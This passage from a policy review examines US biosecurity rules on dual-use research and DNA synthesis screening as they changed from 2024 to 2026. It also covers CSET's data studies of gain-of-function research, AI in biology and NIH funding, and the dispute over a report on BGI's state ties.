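| Policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens | The institution weighs risks and benefits and the funder reviews them | Bound, if the experiment met the policy's definitions | Not bound |
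| Framework for DNA synthesis screening | Purchases only from suppliers that attest to screening | Bound | Not bound |
| Federal biosafety manual | Good practice for handling dangerous microbes | Guidance, unless the grant made it a condition | Guidance |
| Federal Select Agent Program | Registration to possess, use or transfer listed agents | Bound | Bound |

The Select Agent Program bound both laboratories because it regulates the pathogen itself. The other binding rules were conditions on federal money, so a company that took none had no duty to follow them. If the pathogen had not been on the program's list, none of the five policies would have bound the private laboratory, though the experiment might have been just as risky. The company might still have followed the manual and used a supplier that screened, since careful firms often do, but the government could not have been sure of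 it.

The screening framework did not require suppliers to screen anybody, even when the customer was a federally funded laboratory. However, a supplier that declined to screen would lose customers with federal grants.

### What has changed since 2024

The toolkit's account of the rules soon went out of date. The White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, weeks after the toolkit appeared. On 5 May, Trump signed an order on the safety and security of biological research, requiring officials to revise or replace both the framework and the policy on dual-use research. Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* criticised the May order for leaving the framework's status uncertain. The administration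 had promised a new framework within 90 days, but took 18 months.

A policy on high-risk research came first, in July 2026. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes NIH director Jay Bhattacharya as saying that some research is too risky to pursue, including dangerous gain-of-function work and international research without proper oversight. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy applies to AI-assisted work when researchers plan to make or modify a dangerous agent that they first designed on a computer. It prohibits purely computational research only if an "entity of concern", such as certain countries, is involved.

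The new screening policy followed on 5 November. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how it works. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check customers and screen orders with NIST-verified software, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

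This meets some of Batalis's recommendations. NIST will test whether screening works, whereas the 2024 framework relied on suppliers to vouch for their own screening, and the controls on benchtop machines are stricter. She also suggested extending screening to privately funded research, which it does not do. If the two laboratories repeated their experiment in 2028, the federally funded one would face much stricter checks on its purchases, while the private one would still have no federal duty to use a certified supplier. It might use one anyway, since a company that sells to both kinds of laboratory may find it simpler to screen everybody.

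*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of coverage in *Science*, reports several specialists' reactions. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy and expected it to add greatly to the workload of biosafety officers, who, according to Batalis, already had too few resources.

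Only Congress can reliably close the gap for private buyers. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in January 2026 that would require screening across the private sector, and the House has its own bipartisan bill. NTI, a non-profit that campaigns for such a law, wants Congress to combine the two bills early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter for mandatory screening, signed by the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and by leaders of American DNA companies. The DNA companies have a commercial reason to support a law, because those that screen now compete with others that avoid the expense. AI companies may find a law attractive because its duties might not fall on them. The November policy, for example, puts the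 duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on AI developers.

American rules also affect suppliers abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US buyers make about 30% to 40% of synthetic DNA purchases worldwide, which gives foreign suppliers a strong reason to comply. The European Union is considering mandatory screening with fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue, while Britain has published only voluntary guidance.

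Most of the American rules still depend on federal grants, so the proposed NIH cuts that Batalis, Quinn and Gelles discussed in *Barron's* could also weaken biosafety. A laboratory that replaces a federal grant with private money may no longer be subject to most federal oversight.

### Choosing what to do first

The toolkit contains far more options than a government could carry out at once, and Batalis does not rank them. Her fourth finding partly explains the omission, since it is hard to rank safeguards when nobody has agreed which outcomes matter most. But officials have to set budgets before that debate ends, and an official with a limited budget could agree with every option and still not know where to start.

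RAND, a much larger policy research organisation, published a strategy in August 2026 that follows similar reasoning. Owens describes nine measures to manage access to dangerous information, disrupt access to materials, detect misuse early and deter attackers. The strategy's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Owens that AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology and that defences should reinforce one another. Like Batalis, RAND treats public health preparedness as a deterrent.

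RAND's strategy covers only large, deliberate attacks that use AI, while half of Batalis's subject is laboratory accidents. The strategy is also more definite about data. Guerra would keep funding large biological datasets but reserve the most easily misused ones for legitimate scientists, whereas Batalis mainly describes how hard it is to decide which data to restrict. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), which appears to summarise the same strategy, adds that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that governments mostly have to deter a state programme. Batalis had left the difference between states and other attackers for future work.

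The nine measures reinforce one another, but officials still need to know which to fund first. Other RAND researchers have tried to answer that question. Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development*, arranged policy and technical options in a common framework and chose seven to develop first. Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, in *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats*, report on a workshop that drew up preliminary plans for a set of safeguards, including who would be responsible for each and how it might fail. Officials could use Batalis's map to see what is missing, but they would need work of this kind to turn it into a programme.

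Her map does suggest one way to begin, by asking how many kinds of harm a safeguard would reduce. Public health capacity does well by that measure because it helps against every outbreak, though mostly after people have fallen ill. DNA screening acts earlier, but it would not prevent an accident in a laboratory that obtained its materials legitimately. Gronvall, who joined Batalis in arguing for mandatory screening in 2024, told *Science* that it is necessary but only one of many tools. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness.

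## Data studies: research papers, patents and the company BGI

CSET's biotechnology researchers have counted papers and patents and read company accounts to try to supply facts that officials need when they want to restrict risky research, cut a research budget or keep a Chinese supplier out of the market. For example, an official who wants to restrict risky research needs to know how much ordinary science the rule would also restrict.

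### How much gain-of-function research there is

For *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (2023), Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues filtered PubMed's roughly 37 million records down to 159,227 candidate papers. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts documents by their text, and used it to identify about 7,000 papers from 2000 to mid-2022 that probably described gain- or loss-of-function research. Experts coded a representative sample of 488.

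Researchers at US institutions contributed to about 53% of the papers and researchers at Chinese institutions to about 21%. A joint paper counts for both countries, and US researchers worked with Chinese institutions more often than with those of any other country. About 29% of the papers reported both gains and losses of function, and 24% dealt directly with vaccines. In 21%, the researchers used a technique that needs no gene-editing tools, so a rule on those tools would not cover that work. The share was 42% among papers that reported only a gain of function.

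The study concludes that governments should not regulate all gain- and loss-of-function research in the same way. Both kinds of experiment use the same methods, so restricting the methods would also hold back safer research, including much work on vaccines. Risk depends on the pathogen and the animals involved, among other things, and less than 1% of the sample concerned pathogens that require the highest level of containment. Scientists also cannot always predict whether a change will strengthen or weaken a pathogen, so a rule that applies only when they expect a gain will miss some experiments that produce one.

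That last point could also support a stricter policy. If nobody can be sure of the result beforehand, a regulator might reasonably review every alteration to the most dangerous pathogens, whatever the researchers expect to happen. Such a rule would still be targeted, and the authors ask policymakers to define the riskiest subset clearly. However, the 7,000 papers they studied cover all pathogens, and they don't estimate how many belong to the subset that people argue about.

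The total of 7,000 is also rough. In tests, the classifier found about 80% of the relevant papers, and about 58% of the papers it flagged were relevant. The report does not make clear whether the total was adjusted for these errors.

The comparison between countries is weaker still, because the data contain only work published in English. They leave out papers in Chinese and experiments that companies keep secret to protect their inventions. China's true share could be higher than 21%, but the study doesn't show by how much. An author's institution also doesn't show where an experiment took place or who paid for it. The researchers also surveyed scientists about the political debate, but only 14 replied, about 4% of those contacted.

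### How biologists use AI

CSET's *Exploring AI Methods in Biology Research* (April 2025), by Batalis, Catherine Aiken and James Dunham, examined more than 29,000 papers that combined AI with biology. The papers dated from 2010 onwards and came from ten subfields, which the researchers chose with experts at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation. They used software to extract the AI tasks and methods mentioned in each paper's title and abstract.

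The most common tasks were classification, diagnosis and segmentation (dividing an image into meaningful parts). The methods changed more over time. Convolutional neural networks, which are widely used to analyse images, were rare in the papers from 2010 to 2014 but were the most common method after that. The researchers also reviewed about 100 clusters of papers that often cite one another, most of which they expected to grow quickly. AI mainly helped scientists interpret images in fields such as cell biology, but in protein structure prediction it mostly processed other kinds of data.

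Most of the published work helps scientists sort large amounts of data, which they were already trying to do, rather than design new organisms. But how often people use a method is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. A handful of papers on AI-designed viruses could matter more for biosecurity than thousands on tumour scans. The ten subfields did not include virology. Abstracts also show only that a team used a method, not whether it helped. The data end in 2024, so they do not cover the AI agents that researchers have tested since.

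### Where NIH money leads

In August 2025 Quinn, Batalis and Rebecca Gelles applied the same kind of mapping to publicly funded research. Their study, *The NIH's Impact on Research and Innovation*, uses the NIH's database of grants and results, which contains more than 3 million papers from 1980 to 2024 and more than 84,000 US patents. The researchers located these papers and patents on CSET's maps of research and patent clusters.

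NIH-funded work accounts for about 1% of the world's scientific papers and 0.04% of its patents, but its indirect reach appears much larger. About half of all research clusters contain at least one NIH-funded paper, and 39% of patent clusters cite these research clusters. The share is 97% among pharmaceutical patent clusters and 93% among biotechnology ones.

Ozempic and similar drugs for diabetes and weight loss show how the two measures differ. None of the four leading products, which together earned more than $41 billion in 2024, has an NIH-funded patent. Their active ingredients all belong to one patent cluster, in which the NIH helped fund only 22 of 2,818 inventions. But that cluster draws on 2,405 research clusters, and 96% of those contain NIH-funded papers.

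The high percentages partly reflect how the study defines a link. It counts a patent cluster as linked to the NIH if its patents cite a research cluster that contains NIH-funded work, even if no patent cites an NIH-funded paper. In medicine, 92% of research clusters contain an NIH-funded paper, so a group of drug patents that cites any medical research is very likely to qualify, whether or not the NIH's contribution mattered to the invention. Many patents cite no papers, and this could hide other links. The study is good evidence that NIH-funded science is present almost everywhere in drug research, but it cannot show which drugs would not exist without the NIH, or how many would be lost after a budget cut of a given size.

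### The case for public funding, and for prizes

CSET's researchers have used these findings to argue against cuts to research funding. In December 2025 they cited the patent study in *Response to 90 FR 54412*, CSET's submission to the White House science office. Basic research takes a long time and benefits many people who never paid for it, so companies have little reason to fund enough of it. The researchers therefore ask the government to sustain funding at every stage, from basic science to practical application. They also recommend shared research infrastructure, support for regional innovation centres and less duplicated paperwork for companies that sell to the government.

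The argument about private incentives is standard economics and does not depend on the patent study. It justifies public funding in general, but not any particular budget. CSET is part of a research university, and such institutions gain from federal grants, although this doesn't make the argument wrong.

Competition with China makes the argument for federal research funding more urgent in Washington. Batalis found in *Federal funding underpins American research across 'hot' AI + bio research clusters* that the NIH and the National Science Foundation play a major part in American research that combines AI with biology. She thought China was poised to take the lead if US efforts faded. The *Barron's* article by Batalis, Quinn and Gelles also appealed to American competitiveness, according to CSET's *Government-Funded Research Seeds Entire Industries. What Would Be Lost Without It* (2026).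 CSET summarises another Batalis article, in *The National Interest*, as warning that funding cuts would make biological research less safe.

The administration tried to cut NIH funding by 40% for the 2026 fiscal year and proposed a further 12% cut for 2027, according to *Comments to OMB Regarding Its Proposed Rule to Revise the Guidance* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington think tank that also opposes the cuts. ITIF adds that the 2027 request would end funding for three of the NIH's institutes and centres.

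Prizes might be a cheaper way to get results, since an agency pays only those who reach its goal. In CSET's *Prize Competitions and the Genesis Mission*, Batalis and Crawford counted 607 federal competitions from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 44 involved AI or scientific data for health and biology, and together they offered $24.6 million. Some paid nothing but still attracted good entrants who wanted recognition or access to government researchers. One NIH competition on pain and addiction led a participating group to set up a research programme on a problem it had never considered.

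Batalis and Crawford argue that prizes should supplement ordinary research funding, not replace it. The sums involved are consistent with this. Skinner, writing for the research policy organisation SSTI, reports that the Energy Department's first round of Genesis Mission funding alone offered up to $5 billion across 278 awards, about 200 times the value of the 44 competitions. Prizes also shift the risk of failure to entrants, who need a laboratory, staff and some existing knowledge before they can compete, all of which someone has to fund. In CSET's *How Prize Competitions Enable AI Innovation*, an earlier post that also favoured prizes, researchers predicted that proposed cuts would "hamstring" research and development. CSET's examples and totals do not show whether a dollar spent on prizes achieves more than a dollar spent on grants.

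### BGI and China's "hybrid economy"

CSET's researchers also worry about China's state investment in biotechnology companies. In May 2024 CSET published *China, Biotechnology and BGI*, by Puglisi and Chryssa Rask, a private equity investor. They argue that China runs a "hybrid economy" in which the line between public and private is so blurred that foreign companies end up competing against a state.

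Puglisi and Rask use the example of BGI, which grew out of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In 2010 a state bank financed its purchase of 128 American sequencing machines, which made it one of the largest DNA sequencing operations in the world. Within the group, BGI Genomics sells sequencing services and MGI Tech makes sequencing machines. Scientists use sequencing to read DNA and begin to learn what genes do, so Puglisi and Rask expect the country that dominates it to shape future medicines and research standards. They also worry that laboratories that send samples to a Chinese company may give it access to genetic information and research ideas.

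The two authors used company disclosures, which they did not verify, and commercial databases to identify 445 companies, banks and other organisations connected with BGI. The figures below are for publicly traded shares, given as a percentage of each whole company.

| | BGI Genomics | MGI Tech |
|---|---|---|
| All publicly traded shares | 59% | 77% |
| Held by BGI insiders and affiliates | 47.5% | 53.3% |
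| Held by state-linked investors | 9.9% | 21.9% |
| Held by either group | 57% | 69% |

Puglisi and Rask emphasise the totals in the last row, which include more than the state's share. Most of each total belongs to insiders and affiliates. Wang Jian, BGI's co-founder, alone holds about 47% of MGI Tech. (The MGI figures add up to more than 69% because firms linked to CITIC, a state-owned group, count in both categories.) The state's full stake could be larger than the table suggests, since 22 of BGI Genomics' 41 private shareholders and 12 of MGI Tech's 16 have government links, but the report doesn't give the sizes of their holdings.

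The label "state-linked" also covers very different investors, from arms of provincial governments to fund managers partly owned by foreign banks such as Deutsche Bank. Puglisi and Rask acknowledge that owning shares does not necessarily mean controlling a company. Their headline finding, that a majority of shareholders have direct or indirect ties to the Chinese Communist Party, has weaker support for BGI Genomics than for MGI Tech. Among BGI Genomics' larger public shareholders, state-affiliated investors fall short of a majority in both the main text's count (11 of 27) and the appendix's (12 of 24).

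The funding records show state involvement more directly. Both companies have received money from government guidance funds, which are public-private investment funds meant to earn a return and advance the state's industrial policy. By the end of 2022, China had 2,107 such funds, which had raised about $920 billion. Their backers can wait longer for a profit than most private investors, an advantage in a field where research takes years. BGI Genomics also raised about $310 million in 2020 from investors that the report describes as entirely state-owned, although its appendix traces one of them to Hillhouse, a private firm.

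Puglisi and Rask go further and call the state the primary source of money for both companies' operations and expansion. They reason that both companies must have raised the money for their growth by selling shares, since neither had much debt or earned enough from its own business, and that many shareholders have state links. The lists of shareholders can't prove that the state was the main source, because an investor who buys existing shares on a stock exchange pays the previous owner, not the company.

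Sales are better evidence that the competition is unfair. In 2021 China issued purchasing rules that favoured 315 local products, including MGI's sequencing machines, and MGI called the move away from foreign products an opportunity. Its share of the Chinese market rose from 13% in 2020 to 39% in 2022. Puglisi and Rask reasonably attribute the rise at least partly to government support, but they don't separate its effect from that of the machines' price or quality. The company was still small outside China, with about 5% of the world market in 2022.

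They doubt that tariffs and export controls would do much good, because biotechnology depends heavily on expertise and data. They recommend protecting Americans' genetic data, helping US and allied companies compete, and revising competition law to account for state-backed rivals. They would also treat research capacity as critical infrastructure, use government purchasing to bring discoveries to market, and work with allies to prepare for misuse.

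Much of this is industrial policy, and the authors approve of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that financed and ordered COVID-19 vaccines. They object to secrecy and the lack of reciprocity rather than to state support itself. Chinese companies can sell in open markets, while foreign companies face barriers in China. Like Batalis and Quinn, they want the government to fund research that private investors neglect.

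### The dispute over the BGI report

In a letter of 17 June 2024, BGI's lawyers accused Puglisi of defamation and demanded that she and CSET retract the report. MGI's lawyers wrote in July and also wanted changes. In *Testimony before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party*, Puglisi (2024) said the companies disputed their ties to the government and to each other, the claim that Chinese policy gives them an advantage, and the treatment of biotechnology as a security matter. BGI has long said that the state neither owns nor controls it. The report's figures don't contradict BGI on ownership, at least for the shares whose size is known, but they don't show how much influence the state has.

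Puglisi, who had left CSET by then, testified on 19 September 2024 that Georgetown had refused to indemnify her, meaning it would not guarantee to cover her legal defence. Georgetown said it would defend her if the companies sued. Both statements can be true, but a promise that takes effect only after a lawsuit is less help to a researcher who already has to answer letters from two law firms.

She also told the committee that the report had met "scathing opposition" within CSET, even though five reviewers had read it and it had passed a fact check. She said colleagues had called her inflexible and that some of their comments closely resembled the companies' later complaints. Her colleagues could have been too sympathetic to China, as she believes, or both groups could have noticed the same weak points in the report. Outsiders would need to read the comments to judge. She said CSET had asked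 her to remove criticism of the Western financial databases that its other studies use, but the published report still contains the criticism.

The legal threats were unresolved when she testified. CSET did not withdraw the report, which is still on its website.

### The Biosecure Act

Puglisi told the committee that the points the companies disputed were central to the debate over the Biosecure Act. The bill would have stopped federal agencies from buying equipment or services from BGI, MGI and several other named Chinese companies, and from using contractors that relied on them for government work. The House of Representatives passed it 306 to 81 in September 2024, but it did not become law that year.

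Congress enacted a revised version in December 2025 as part of the annual defence authorisation act. The final text names no companies, but it covers biotechnology firms on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which included BGI and MGI when the law passed. It also gives the White House budget office a year to publish a broader list of companies of concern.

Puglisi had argued that some other company would always take BGI's place in the debate, so the United States should deal with China's system as a whole. A list that officials can update partly addresses this problem, since Congress need not pass a new law for each company, but it still deals with companies one at a time. The law also works through federal money, like most American rules on risky research, so a private laboratory with no federal contracts or grants can still send its samples to BGI.
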